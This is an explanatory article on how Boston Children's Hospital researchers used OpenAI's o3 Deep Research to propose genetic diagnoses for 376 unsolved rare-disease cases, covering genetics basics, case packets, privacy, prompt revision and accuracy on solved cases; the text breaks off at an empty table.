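# How Boston Children's Hospital used an OpenAI model to help diagnose 18 patients with rare diseases

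## Why children can remain undiagnosed after their DNA is sequenced

Researchers at Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard University and OpenAI gave 376 unsolved rare-disease cases to o3 Deep Research, an OpenAI model that searches the web and writes a report with sources. The model proposed genetic explanations, and people judged and tested them and made the diagnoses. Eighteen cases ended in a confirmed diagnosis, according to OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (18 June 2026). The study appeared in the journal NEJM AI the same day.

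*AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (Anthony, 2026) reported that many of the 18 patients are now adults. One of them, Kyra Benton, first had trouble with her karate stances at nine and was diagnosed about a week before she turned 28. Some cases in the study concerned children who had died suddenly, and others concerned patients with neurodevelopmental, neuromuscular or early psychotic illness. Physicians confirmed the results, but two of the hospital's main researchers on the project, Catherine Brownstein and Alan Beggs, are research geneticists with PhDs. Brownstein said in a recorded public discussion, OpenAI's *How AI Helps Solve Medical Mysteries at Boston Children's Hospital* (2026), that she seldom meets the families.

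### Genes, variants and inheritance

A genome is a person's complete DNA. It is about 3 billion chemical letters, or bases, long, and each person has two copies, one from each parent. Roughly 20,000 stretches of it, called genes, carry instructions for making proteins. The protein-coding parts of the genes make up the exome, which is about 1% of the genome according to the National Cancer Institute's *NCI Dictionary of Genetics Terms*. Exome sequencing reads only this part, while genome sequencing reads nearly all of the DNA.

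Exome sequencing costs less than genome sequencing but is less complete. According to *Recommendations for the re-analysis of existing genomic data from patients with epilepsy* (Robertson, Tan and colleagues, 2026), it covers some regions thinly, generally misses variants outside the coding parts of the genome and makes large chromosome rearrangements harder to detect. A child can therefore have a negative exome result and still carry the responsible variant in DNA that the test did not sequence.

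A variant is a place where a person's DNA differs from the reference human sequence. Beggs estimated that one patient's data contains perhaps 500,000 variants, nearly all of them harmless. Those that cause disease usually do so by disrupting a protein. A missense variant swaps one of the protein's building blocks (amino acids) for another, and a nonsense variant puts a stop signal partway through the protein's instructions. A frameshift variant adds or removes DNA letters in a way that makes the cell misread everything after them. *Genomic reanalysis of a pan-European rare-disease resource yields new diagnoses* (Laurie, Steyaert and colleagues, 2025) reported 461 small disease-causing variants in previously undiagnosed families, of which 249 were missense and 187 were nonsense or frameshift. Larger changes, called structural variants, can delete, duplicate or reverse whole stretches of a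 chromosome.

One damaged copy of a gene makes a child ill only if the other copy can't compensate. In dominant disease, one damaged copy is enough, either because half the usual amount of protein is too little or because the faulty protein interferes with the good one. According to MedlinePlus, a parent with a dominant condition has a 50% chance of passing it to each child. Recessive disease requires damage to both copies. Typically both parents are healthy and carry one damaged copy each, so each child has a 25% chance of inheriting both. X-linked disease comes from a damaged gene on the X chromosome. Boys have only one X, so they have no second copy, and they often inherit the damaged one from a healthy mother.

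A de novo variant is present in the child but in neither parent. It arises in an egg, a sperm or the early embryo. Some severe genetic diseases occur when only one copy of a gene is damaged, so a single de novo variant can cause such a disease in a family with no history of it.

To see these patterns, a laboratory sequences the child and both biological parents, who are called a trio. Malmgren, Kvarnung and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic yield of 1000 trio analyses with exome and genome sequencing*, describe a decade of this work at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm. They found a likely cause in 393 of 1,000 patients, divided as follows.

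| Inheritance | What the trio shows | Solved cases |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant, de novo | Variant in the child, in neither parent | 177 (45%) |
| Recessive | Both copies damaged in the child, usually one from each parent | 125 (32%) |
| Dominant, inherited | Variant in the child and usually in one parent | 40 (10%) |
| X-linked, inherited | Variant on the child's X, with the mother as carrier | 27 (7%) |
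| X-linked, de novo | Variant on the child's X, in neither parent | 23 (6%) |

Half the diagnoses involved de novo variants, which are hard to pick out from the child's DNA alone. The trio method assumes that a variant in a healthy parent cannot cause a severe dominant disease. Malmgren and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption sometimes fails, because a parent may carry the variant without symptoms, or with symptoms so mild that no doctor recorded them.

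### Working through a trio by hand

At the OpenAI event, Brownstein described her routine. She starts with genes already linked to disease, in case an earlier analyst missed something. If she has a full trio, she then looks for de novo variants. Everyone carries some of these, so finding one does not show that it caused the disease. Next she checks genes in which the child inherited a variant from each parent, and then larger deletions and duplications, many of which also occur in healthy people.

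She then checks each variant that still looks interesting. She consults databases to see whether it is common in the population and whether it is likely to harm the protein. If the variant is still plausible, she reads the literature on the gene. She may spend several hours on a variant before finding a fact that rules it out, and then she starts again on the next one.

The analysis takes hours because there is so much data to review. Beggs described a table of some 500,000 rows, one for each variant, with 20 to 30 columns of information such as how common the change is, which gene it might affect, and whether it is likely to do damage. Removing the common variants still leaves several thousand, and sometimes 10,000, spread over 500 to 1,000 genes. The Stockholm team narrows its tables by keeping small variants that fewer than 1% of people carry and that fall in or at the edge of a coding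 region.

No analyst knows all the genes that remain. Beggs said that he knows one small set well and Brownstein knows another. He also said there are 8,000 to 9,000 known disease genes, whereas Malmgren and colleagues use a standard catalog of about 4,800. Beggs may have been counting rare diseases instead, since his figure is close to common counts of them and one gene can cause several diseases.

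Estimates of how long a case takes vary enormously. *How AI Is Speeding Up the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases* (Spichak, 2026) recounts that Brownstein spent six years of her doctorate on a single family. Laurie and colleagues report that their experts needed an average of 42.8 minutes per patient. But in their European project, software had already cut each case to about nine small variants before an expert looked, and for most of the analysis it searched only agreed lists of between 230 and 1,820 genes. Most of the time goes into the open-ended search, because review is quick once somebody has decided where to look.

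### How many patients have no answer, and for how long

OpenAI says roughly half of rare-disease patients remain undiagnosed after extensive testing and specialist review. Studies that count only patients whose DNA was sequenced tend to find a higher share. In Stockholm, no likely cause was found for 61% of trios. Tengsujaritkul, Louthrenoo and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic and clinical utility of exome sequencing and chromosomal microarray in children*, pooled the published research on children with developmental delay or intellectual disability and found that exome sequencing diagnosed 37%, leaving 63% undiagnosed. In the hospital program behind *Short-read genome sequencing at population scale*, 71% of children with a suspected rare disease had no diagnosis after a trio analysis.

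Laurie and colleagues put the share of patients diagnosed by sequencing at 20 to 70%, depending on the disease, the method and which patients a program admits. Some of the rest have no single-gene disease, so further searching will not find one.

The best recent evidence on how long a diagnosis takes comes from Europe. Faye, Crocione and colleagues (2024), in *Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays*, surveyed 6,507 people in 41 countries and found a mean of 4.7 years from first symptoms to confirmed diagnosis. The median was only about nine months, but a quarter of patients waited around five years or more, which pulls up the mean. The mean was 5.9 years for genetic diseases, and 10.4 years for patients whose symptoms began between the ages of 10 and 19. Nearly three quarters of patients were misdiagnosed at least once. The analysis covered only people who eventually got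 a diagnosis, so the true delays are probably longer.

Chris Nicholson of OpenAI cited an average of six to seven years to reach a diagnosis when he introduced the company's event. *Repercussions of Diagnostic Delay in Rare Diseases* (Batista, Valente and colleagues, 2026) reports that an international research consortium set a goal that, by 2027, every patient with a suspected rare disease would be diagnosed within one year.

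Stav Rones, a software engineer who took part in the Boston hospital's research, told the same audience about his long search for a diagnosis. He noticed pain and limited movement as a teenage athlete and was first misdiagnosed. It took three to four years to establish that the problem was neurological, and at least five more to establish that it was genetic. Knowing which disease he had helped him plan a family and connect with a company that is developing a drug for it.

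### Why a negative result can change

People's understanding of a patient's inherited DNA changes after the test, even though the DNA itself stays essentially the same. This is the reason for reanalysis, which means examining existing sequence data again using newer knowledge.

The most obvious reason a diagnosis can come long after sequencing is that researchers keep finding new links between genes and diseases. The Stockholm clinic could check about 2,700 disease genes when it began its trio work in 2012, compared with 4,800 now. The pace varies by field. Robertson and colleagues report that one widely used list of epilepsy genes gained 244 entries in two and a half years, while the median gain for comparable lists was 27. *Diagnostic yield of genome sequencing for children with intellectual disability* includes a patient with ReNU syndrome, which researchers first described in 2024. The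 same data would very likely have produced a negative report before that year.

A variant's classification can also change. Laboratories place variants on a scale from benign to pathogenic, and a variant in the middle category, "uncertain significance", is not enough to support a diagnosis. *Implementation of a medical genomics program for rare diseases in Uruguay* reports that 24.4% of the program's cases ended with nothing firmer than a variant of this kind. As more patients with the same variant are found, laboratories revise their classifications, and many record them in ClinVar, a public database.

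Laurie and colleagues examined why earlier analysts had passed over their 461 small variants. Sixty-seven were in genes that the standard catalog linked to a disease only after the project began at the start of 2018. Another 117 had gained a new or revised ClinVar entry since then. A further 70 were already listed in ClinVar as pathogenic, but earlier analysts had thought the patient's symptoms matched poorly. The largest group, 207 variants, had no ClinVar entry, and the project's specialists classified them. New or revised catalog entries account for about 40% of the total. Most of the rest depended on judgment about genes already in the catalog, which is harder to automate than checking a database for updates.

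Laboratories can also find more in old data by using newer software. The Stockholm laboratory added software to detect structural variants in 2017, and in 2019 it added software to detect repeat expansions, in which a short DNA sequence recurs too many times. A child may also develop a new symptom that points to a gene nobody had considered, though Robertson and colleagues warn that the laboratory is not always told.

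Sometimes one team keeps searching for a diagnosis that another team has already made. According to OpenAI, this can happen because symptoms, test results and family histories are scattered across databases that use different identifiers and vocabularies. Seven of the 18 Boston diagnoses were of this kind.

A diagnosis can go unnoticed in data that a hospital already holds. In a study of 744 families, some of them from Boston, genome sequencing diagnosed 29%, usually after exome sequencing had found no diagnosis. According to Boston Children's Hospital's breakdown, diagnosing only 8% of the families required genome sequencing, and reanalyzing the old exome data would have diagnosed the other 21%.

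Hospitals nevertheless reanalyze sequencing data irregularly. Laurie and colleagues attribute this to the time, cost and range of specialists required. Many services use an informal interval of two to three years, and Robertson and colleagues now suggest 12 months for epilepsy. In Stockholm, where more than 600 of the 1,000 trios remain unsolved, the clinic reanalyzed 97 in about ten years.

### The Manton Center and its backlog

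The Boston cases came through the Manton Center for Orphan Disease Research, which Boston Children's Hospital founded in 2008 with the Manton Foundation. "Orphan" is an older word for rare, and in the United States a rare disease is one that affects fewer than 200,000 people. About 30 million Americans have a rare disease. Beggs directs the center, a network of clinicians and scientists across the hospital, and Brownstein is scientific director of its gene discovery group. Patients, including adults, can refer themselves. Brownstein recalled a diagnosis for a 91-year-old man whose condition ran through three generations of his family.

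Published figures for the center's caseload differ, probably because they count different things. In June 2026 the center was working with over 3,500 people, according to NBC News' *AI helped diagnose 18 children whose rare diseases had stumped doctors*. At the event that OpenAI posted on 1 August 2026, Beggs said that perhaps 2,000 of the 5,000 enrolled families still lack a diagnosis, while Brownstein spoke of about 3,100 cases. Only Beggs's estimate of 2,000 describes the backlog.

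Brownstein told NBC News that the hospital routinely screens its patients' genomes against newly identified genes, often without result. Beggs said that his team had 10 or 15 years of accumulated data and had not had the chance to revisit many of the cases. Both statements can be true because checking a genome for one new gene is much less work than reviewing the whole case again.

At the European project's pace of 43 minutes per patient, one analyst would need about 1,400 hours, or about 35 working weeks, to review 2,000 families once, and the next review would be due within one to three years. That pace depends on software first picking out the few variants worth an expert's attention. Brownstein can spend several hours on a variant that doesn't lead to a diagnosis.

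## Which patients and records were given to the model

### How the work began and who paid for it

By March 2025 Brownstein was working with an OpenAI engineer on ways to diagnose patients faster. That month she told The Harvard Crimson that they had possible diagnoses for "a handful of individuals" who had none before. She held a grant from NextGenAI, a program OpenAI had announced on 4 March to support AI research and teaching.

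The program's $50 million was for 15 institutions, including Harvard, the University of Oxford and the Boston Public Library. According to OpenAI's *Introducing NextGenAI* (2025), the money covered research grants, computing and access to the company's models, so some of the support was credits for OpenAI's platform. Several later reports on the study, including Çelebi's *Harvard and Boston Children’s use AI to revisit unsolved genetic cases* (2026) and TechBriefly (2026), said the whole $50 million went to Boston Children's. The size of Brownstein's grant is not public.

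The team did the research during 2025, according to NBC News. OpenAI says it "helped support" the study. The paper's abstract credits the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development "and others", according to the copy accompanying a forum post by Najeeb (2026), *18 children had illnesses so rare doctors were stumped*. A later grant for the next stage of the work comes from the separate OpenAI Foundation.

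The paper's first author is Aaron Jaech, whose name also appears in the credits for o1, an earlier OpenAI model. The co-authors include Brownstein, Beggs and Suyash Shringarpure, a statistical geneticist at OpenAI. OpenAI supplied the model, some of the support and some of the authors, and it has an interest in a good result. It also wrote the most detailed account of the patients' records that is free to read, so the company is the source of much of the public information about them.

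### The four groups of patients

The 376 cases fell into four groups of very different sizes.

| Group | Cases | Share of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden unexpected death in pediatrics | 200 | 53% |
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 100 | 27% |
| Rare neuromuscular disease | 61 | 16% |
| Early psychosis | 15 | 4% |

All of these patients' cases had been analyzed before. OpenAI says many had already gone through several commercial or hospital analysis systems, and that teams from different specialties had discussed them. It doesn't say how many earlier reviews each patient had, or how the researchers picked these 376 cases from a much larger backlog. The choice could have affected the result, since cases are easier to solve with good data from both parents.

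More than half of the cases were children who had died. Sudden unexpected death in pediatrics is the death of an apparently healthy child that remains unexplained after an autopsy, an investigation of the scene and further tests. In a child under one, it is called sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS). Boston Children's studies these deaths through its Robert's Program. *Copy Number Variation and Structural Genomic Findings in 116 Cases* (Brownstein, Douard et al., 2022) describes how the program obtained an earlier set of 116 cases. Some came from the medical examiner's office in San Diego, under a California law that allows research on SIDS. Parents, physicians, medical examiners and other researchers referred the rest to the program, which asked the parents for consent.

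By 2022, those 116 children had all had exome sequencing, followed by a chromosomal microarray, a test that detects missing or extra stretches of DNA. When the researchers found such a change, they checked the exome data for damage to the other copy of any affected gene. Five children had deletions that the team classified as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, but nobody had previously linked the associated diseases to sudden death. The 200 cases given to the model may include many of the same children, though neither OpenAI nor the paper's abstract confirms this.

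The model had less information about this group than about the others. Doctors had recorded few symptoms, because most of the children seemed well until they died. In the 2022 set, the average age at death was 5.7 months, and only three of the 116 children had a history of seizures with fever. Brownstein and colleagues also list non-genetic factors that contribute to these deaths, such as sleeping position, bed-sharing and exposure to tobacco. About 30% of the children whose sleeping arrangements were recorded had been sharing a bed or other surface. Some of the 200 children probably had no single-gene disease to find, and only two were diagnosed.

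The 61 neuromuscular patients had diseases of the muscles or of the nerves that control them. Beggs specializes in this field, and since 1992 he has run a research program at the hospital that covers muscular dystrophies and congenital myopathies, which are muscle diseases present from birth. Kyra Benton was one of the 61 patients. NBC News reports that before the study, neither a neuromuscular specialist in New York nor, later, doctors at Boston Children's could identify her illness.

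The neurodevelopmental group was broad, and included a patient with vitiligo, a disease in which the skin loses its pigment. At OpenAI's event, Brownstein discussed what appears to be the same patient, who she said also had a heart defect and high blood pressure in the lungs. She thought the patient was about case number 151 at a center that now has some 3,100, and said her team had examined the case several times.

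The smallest group was 15 children and adolescents with early psychosis. Psychosis involves losing touch with reality, through hallucinations or false beliefs, and it rarely begins in childhood. Brownstein has worked for years to find genetic causes of very early cases.

Neither OpenAI's account nor the abstract covers how patients in these last three groups were recruited. The number of these patients who referred themselves to the Manton Center is also not public.

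### What was in a case packet

For each patient, the team put together a de-identified case packet with a clinical section, usually short, and a long table of genetic variants.

The main clinical information was a list of terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard catalog that gives each clinical feature its own code. Beggs said at OpenAI's event that there is a code for weakness and another for foot drop, in which weak ankle muscles let the front of the foot drag. One doctor may write "floppy" and another "low muscle tone", but both descriptions get the same code, and databases of genetic diseases use these codes too, which makes it much easier to compare a patient with published cases. However, a list of codes alone does not show how severe each problem is or in what order the problems appeared.

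Some packets also contained clinicians' notes. The abstract in Najeeb's post lists these notes among the regular inputs, but OpenAI calls them occasional, so many packets probably had none. The team also included any descriptive diagnosis a doctor had given the patient, such as "congenital myopathy", which describes the kind of illness without identifying the gene.

The packet also included the patient's age and sex. Sex matters for judging X-linked disease, and age helps to rule diseases out, since a disorder that usually begins in middle age is unlikely to explain weakness in a toddler.

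The rest of the packet was the filtered variant table. Three billion bases yield about 500,000 rows, according to Beggs, and removing the common variants leaves at most about 10,000. Shringarpure said the model received between 1,000 and 10,000 variants.

The figure of 500,000 is only a rough guide, since Beggs also said that data sets can contain millions of entries. The number depends on whether a laboratory sequenced the exome or the whole genome, and the number of the 376 patients who had each type of sequencing is not public.

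Even after filtering, the table held hundreds of times as many variants as the roughly nine per patient that experts in the European reanalysis project had to review, so the model had to do much of the searching that takes a human analyst a long time.

According to OpenAI, the table listed each remaining variant's rarity, predicted effect on the protein, and ClinVar classification, along with the quality of the sequencing signal in each available family member. Most packets had data from a full trio. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the unfiltered table's 20 to 30 columns the team kept.

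### An invented example

The packet below is fictional. The HPO codes are real, but the patient is not, and letters stand in for the names of genes.

- Age and sex: 6 years, male
- Descriptive diagnosis: muscle disease of unknown cause
- Clinician's note: walked at 22 months, trips often, both parents healthy
- HPO terms: motor delay (HP:0001270); muscle weakness (HP:0001324); foot dorsiflexor weakness, the catalog's name for the weakness behind foot drop (HP:0009027); scoliosis, a sideways curve of the spine (HP:0002650)

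| Row | Gene | How many people carry it | Predicted effect on the protein | ClinVar | Child | Mother | Father |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | None on record | Frameshift | No entry | One copy (42 reads) | Absent (38 reads) | Absent (40 reads) |
| 2 | B | 1 in 5,000 | Missense, probably damaging | Uncertain significance | One copy (35 reads) | One copy (33 reads) | Absent (36 reads) |
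| 3 | B | 1 in 20,000 | Nonsense | Likely pathogenic | One copy (37 reads) | Absent (41 reads) | One copy (39 reads) |
| 4 | C | None on record | Missense, probably damaging | No entry | One copy (9 reads) | Absent (31 reads) | Absent (5 reads) |
| 5 | D | 1 in 150 | Missense, probably harmless | Benign | One copy (44 reads) | Absent (37 reads) | One copy (40 reads) |

An analyst or a model can use the real gene names in the gene column to search outside the packet for which diseases each gene causes and what researchers have published about it.

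The next column shows how rare the variant is, based on databases of many people's DNA. One person in 150 carries the variant in row 5. A severe dominant disease affects far fewer people than that, so this variant is very unlikely to cause one by itself.

A variant's predicted effect comes partly from reading the genetic code and partly from estimation. A frameshift or nonsense variant usually prevents the cell from making a working protein. A missense variant may ruin the protein or make no difference, and software can only estimate which.

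In the ClinVar column, "no entry" means no laboratory has submitted the variant. This is common for very rare variants and is not evidence that the variant is harmless.

The last three columns show who has the variant and how far to trust the result. A sequencing machine reads short fragments of DNA and covers each position many times. The number of reads at a position is called the depth. If a child has a variant on one of their two copies of a gene, about half of the reads should show it. That pattern is clear with 42 reads, but with only nine, a few faulty reads can look like a real variant.

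Low depth in a parent causes a different error. Suppose the father in row 4 carries the variant on one copy. Each read has an even chance of coming from his other, normal copy, so the chance that all five do is (1/2)^5, or about 3%. The child's variant would then look de novo even though it was inherited. With the 40 reads in row 1, the chance of this error is about one in a trillion. A table with thousands of rows has many places where an error with a 3% chance could occur. At OpenAI's event, Shringarpure singled out depth as something an analyst must check before trusting a variant.

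Two explanations remain in this example. Row 1 looks like a de novo variant, which could cause a dominant disease in a child with healthy parents. Rows 2 and 3 together fit a recessive disease, because the boy inherited a different damaged copy of gene B from each parent. The table doesn't show whether damage to gene A or to gene B causes weak ankles and a curved spine. If that is known, it is in the medical literature. A real packet presents the same problem with thousands of rows instead of five.

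### What the team left out

The model did not receive the patients' raw sequence data, full medical records, laboratory results or images such as scans. At OpenAI's event, Shringarpure said the team put a lot of effort into curating the variant tables and symptom lists. He hopes a future model could do this work itself from a person's complete record and genome file, but the team has not tested that.

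This preparation limited what the model could find. If the filter removed the responsible variant, that variant did not appear in the table. An important symptom that nobody had coded could reach the model only if the packet included a clinician's note mentioning it.

The tables also suited some kinds of variant better than others. OpenAI says that the researchers did not systematically evaluate structural variants, repeat expansions, variants deep inside the noncoding stretches of genes, or mosaicism, in which only some of a person's cells carry a variant. Any of these can cause disease. The deletions that Brownstein and colleagues found in five of the 116 children who died suddenly are structural variants, and detecting them took a separate test. In one psychosis case, the model did infer a large deletion from a run of poor-quality signals in the table, but only because the team had kept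 the signal-quality information.

### How the team handled privacy

OpenAI says that the study used de-identified information. De-identification removes details that connect data to a person, such as names, addresses and record numbers. OpenAI also says that no "protected health information", the US legal term for health information that can be traced to an individual, was used or sent outside approved environments. Brownstein told Anthony that privacy protections are central to using this kind of technology.

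OpenAI doesn't specify what the approved environments were. According to its *Boston Children’s uses AI to unlock new diagnoses* (2026), the hospital has a secure internal version of ChatGPT for its research, clinical and administrative staff. Whether the study ran there is not public. Brownstein said at the later event that outside clinicians who want to run the workflow securely on their own patients still have to come to Boston Children's.

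Genetic data is harder to make anonymous than most medical data because a person's combination of rare variants is close to unique. Someone with another sample of the same person's DNA could match it to the data even with the name removed, and a table of several thousand rare variants is more than enough to do this. Shringarpure worked on genomic privacy at Stanford before he joined OpenAI.

A model that searches the web raises a further privacy concern because it sends its search terms to outside services. A search for a gene and a common symptom reveals almost nothing about a patient, but a search that combines a list of symptoms with an exact variant carried by only one family reveals much more. In its account, OpenAI does not say whether the team restricted what the model could include in a search.

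## How the model was instructed and tested on solved cases

### What o3 Deep Research was

OpenAI added a feature called deep research to ChatGPT on 2 February 2025. A user asks a question and gets back a report with citations. Each report took between 5 and 30 minutes, according to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025). The feature ran on an early version of o3 that OpenAI had adapted for browsing the web and analyzing data. The o3 model is one of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering.

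According to OpenAI's developer guide *Deep research*, the model could search the web, open a page, or find a passage within a page. It planned a series of these steps and changed the plan when a search found nothing useful or turned up something unexpected. It could also write and run small programs, for instance to sort a table. The finished report had citations beside the statements they supported, so readers could check the sources.

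OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained the model with reinforcement learning. OpenAI created browsing tasks in many fields, some with one correct answer and others with a marking guide. Another model graded the attempts, and training made the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. In its account of the Boston study, OpenAI calls the model general-purpose and contrasts it with systems built for the life sciences.

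According to OpenAI's specification page, *o3-deep-research*, the model's built-in knowledge stopped at 1 June 2024. It could find links between genes and diseases discovered after that date only by searching the web, so web search was essential for reanalyzing old cases.

The specification also limits the model to handling 200,000 tokens at once. A token is a fragment of text, on average a little shorter than an English word. A table with 10,000 variants would leave 20 tokens per row, which is too few for a gene name, a frequency, a predicted effect, a ClinVar entry and the signal quality for three people. A table with 1,000 variants fits easily. The team may have shortened the largest tables or supplied them as files for the model to search, but OpenAI doesn't explain how the team handled them.

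OpenAI warned at launch that the model sometimes made up facts, had trouble telling authoritative sources from rumor, and often failed to convey how uncertain its answers were.

Much stronger models have come out since the study. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down the study's model, o3-deep-research, in its service for developers on 23 July 2026, five weeks after the paper came out, and recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as a substitute. The original o3 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, and OpenAI now recommends GPT-6.1 Sol in its place. An unofficial directory of the models on Microsoft's cloud, *o3-deep-research*, lists a copy of the study's model that will retire on 26 December. After that, outside researchers will need special access from OpenAI to repeat the study with the same model, though they could still run the same kind of test on a better one.

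### What the team asked the model to do

The team asked the model to identify the gene, and the variant or variants in it, that most plausibly explained each patient's illness. The model also had to justify its answer, which had to fit the patient's clinical features, the variants in the table, the disease's inheritance pattern, and the published literature on the gene.

In the invented case of the six-year-old boy with weak ankles and a curved spine, his table leaves two plausible explanations: a de novo frameshift in gene A, or two different variants in gene B, one from each parent. The model would search the literature to choose between them. Suppose it found that losing one copy of gene A causes severe epilepsy, which the boy doesn't have, and that damage to both copies of gene B causes a muscle disease with late walking, foot drop and scoliosis. In its report, the model would then propose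 gene B, cite the papers, and explain why gene A fits poorly even though its variant looks more damaging. It should also point out a weakness in the argument, which is that ClinVar lists one of the two gene B variants only as being of "uncertain significance".

An expert can check each step of such a report. If the cited papers describe a disease that begins at 40, the expert can reject the candidate in minutes.

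A lot of existing software only combines the variant table with the patient's features, scores each gene, and returns a ranked list. Segal, McEntagart and colleagues (2026), in *Defining an approach to empower clinical geneticists to do genomic reanalysis*, used a program of this general kind called SimulConsult. It calculates a "pertinence metric" from the patient's findings and from whether one or both copies of each gene carry a variant. An analyst can use a ranked list to decide where to look first, but may still have to work out why a gene ranked highly and whether the literature supports it. OpenAI describes its own approach as "explanation-first", but a written argument takes longer to check than a score and can be convincing when it is wrong.

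Beggs said at OpenAI's event that a report usually listed between two and half a dozen possibilities, and that sometimes none of them was right. Even six is far fewer than the 500 to 1,000 genes in a filtered variant table. His description doesn't quite match OpenAI's written account, which says the prompt asked for one single-gene cause. Perhaps the model put one explanation first and listed alternatives after it, but OpenAI's account doesn't include a sample report.

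When people use deep research in ChatGPT, another model first asks them questions and rewrites their request in more detail. According to OpenAI, the version for developers skips this stage and doesn't ask for missing information, so the prompt has to contain everything the model needs. OpenAI doesn't say which version the Boston team used. Shringarpure said he began by asking Beggs and Brownstein what problem to give the model, what output they wanted, which pitfalls it should avoid and what good practice looks like. The public accounts describe the prompt but don't give its wording.

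### How the team revised the prompt

The team developed the prompt using solved cases, which clinicians had already diagnosed. They gave the model the patient's data without the diagnosis and compared its answer with the recorded one. Brownstein told Spichak that she was skeptical at first, and the model's early attempts went badly.

The researchers looked for patterns in the wrong answers. Shringarpure said at OpenAI's event that the model made mistakes similar to those of human analysts, because the data is technically difficult for both. When a mistake kept recurring, the team added a warning to the prompt. He gave the example of trusting a variant with low sequencing depth, or too few reads.

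At low depth, read errors can look like a real variant. Suppose a child has two normal copies of a gene, and one read in 100 shows a wrong letter at a given position. If a position has only five reads, the chance that exactly two are wrong is about 1 in 1,000. If each wrong letter is equally likely, those two will show the same one a third of the time. So at about one position in 3,000, two of the five reads will agree on a variant that doesn't exist. That is close to the half of the reads expected to show a real variant on one copy.

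An exome has about 30 million positions. If 1% of them had five reads, errors of this kind would create about 100 false variants. Nearly all of these would be missing from population databases and from both parents, so they would look like rare de novo variants. With 40 reads, two wrong ones make up only 5%, so an analyst would not mistake them for an inherited or de novo variant on one copy. Laboratory software removes many such errors before anyone sees the table, but some remain.

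Sequencing depth varies enough in real data for this to matter. In *A three-year follow-up study evaluating clinical utility of exome sequencing*, depth averaged 76 reads, but about 13% of the targeted positions had 20 or fewer.

As the team revised the prompt, the share of correct answers rose to between 80 and 90%, according to Shringarpure. At that point he thought the output was worth an analyst's time. He didn't give the starting share or say how many versions of the prompt the team tried. The improvement most likely came from the revised instructions, although Brownstein told Spichak that the model improved quickly. OpenAI says o3-deep-research doesn't support fine-tuning (further training on new examples), and the company's account of the study mentions only prompt development.

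### The results on solved cases

OpenAI reports results for three sets of solved cases.

| Solved cases | Number | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed rare conditions | 51 | Correct gene and variant in both runs | 48 (94%) |
| Neuromuscular disease | 57 | Correct diagnosis in both runs | 45 (79%) |
| Long-read genomes | 15 | Correct gene | 15 (100%) |
| Long-read genomes | 15 | Both disease-causing copies identified | 12 (80%) |

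The team ran the mixed and neuromuscular cases twice because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Counting a case as correct only if both runs were right is a strict standard. In the neuromuscular cases, the model's accuracy per run was 79% if it was wrong both times in the other 12 cases, and 89% if it was right once in each of them. Both figures are close to the 80 to 90% that Shringarpure remembered.

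A typical report named several possibilities, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the results in the table count the correct gene anywhere in the list or only when it came first. Finding the right gene among six candidates is still useful, but it is an easier test than putting it first.

The neuromuscular score is noticeably lower than the score for mixed conditions, and the gap is wider than chance would usually produce. OpenAI doesn't explain the gap. One likely reason is that many neuromuscular diseases cause similar weakness, so a list of symptoms rules out fewer genes. The mixed group probably includes more patients with an unusual combination of features that points to one disease.

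The third set came from long-read sequencing. Standard machines read DNA in fragments of a few hundred letters at most, whereas long-read machines read fragments of thousands of letters or more. Long reads make some large changes easier to detect and can show whether two variants lie on the same copy of a gene or different copies. This is crucial in recessive disease, because two variants on one copy leave the other copy working.

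The second long-read result covers both disease-causing copies of the gene, which implies that these 15 patients had recessive diseases. In three of them, the model identified the right gene but not the damage to both copies. That would not be enough to diagnose a recessive disease, but an analyst would still know which gene to examine for the missing variant.

All three sets are small, so they give only rough estimates of the model's accuracy. At 95% confidence, 48 out of 51 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 84 to 98%, and 45 out of 57 with about 67 to 88%. Even a perfect score on 15 cases is compatible with a true accuracy of about 80%.

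### Brownstein's twentieth case

Brownstein gives a different account of when she became convinced. She said at OpenAI's event that the team gave the model 20 solved cases and it got 19 right. The researchers then rechecked the one it seemed to have missed, and Brownstein told Spichak, "We were wrong." The patient had two genetic problems, and the model had found both, while the team had been looking at only one variant.

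It isn't clear how these 20 cases relate to the sets in OpenAI's written account. They may have been an early batch from the 51 mixed cases or a separate group. The similar proportions, 95% of 20 and 94% of 51, are weak evidence of overlap because they could easily come from different patients.

The episode is good evidence that the model could do more than repeat a recorded diagnosis. It also shows a problem with using recorded diagnoses as the answer key. The team rechecked the case where the model and the record disagreed. If one of the other 19 records was also incomplete and the model gave the same incomplete answer, the team would have counted it as correct and had no reason to recheck it.

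It is easy to miss that a patient has two genetic diseases. Brownstein said that an analyst who finds one plausible variant is tempted to attribute every symptom to it. Symptoms of the second disease can then make the patient seem to have an unusual form of the first.

### What the confidence scores meant

The model also scored its confidence in its answers. On the solved cases, the mean minimum score was 85.6 when the model was consistently correct and 42.1 when its answer was incorrect or unknown, according to OpenAI. OpenAI doesn't define "mean minimum", but the team most likely took the lower score from each case's two runs and averaged those.

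The gap between the two averages is large, so the scores were informative. The team used them to direct reviewers to the most promising candidates. OpenAI says the scores were not calibrated probabilities and did not replace evidence or expert judgment.

If the model's scores were calibrated, answers with a score of 85 would be right 85% of the time, just as it rains on about 80% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain. Nobody has shown that this is true of the model. The averages also don't show how much the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped. Wrong answers could average 42 if they all scored close to 42, or if some scored 85 and others scored almost nothing. The second case would be much more likely to mislead a reviewer.

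The lower average also comes from few cases. In three mixed cases and 12 neuromuscular cases, the model was correct in fewer than two runs. It is unclear whether the three long-read cases with an incomplete answer belong in the count.

Even a score that worked well on solved cases would be less reliable on unsolved ones, because the model's answers are right much less often there. Suppose the model gives a high score to 90% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. The table applies these made-up rates to 1,000 solved cases, where the model is right 90% of the time, and 1,000 unsolved cases, where it is right 5% of the time.

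| Cases | Right answers with a high score | Wrong answers with a high score | Share of high scores that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
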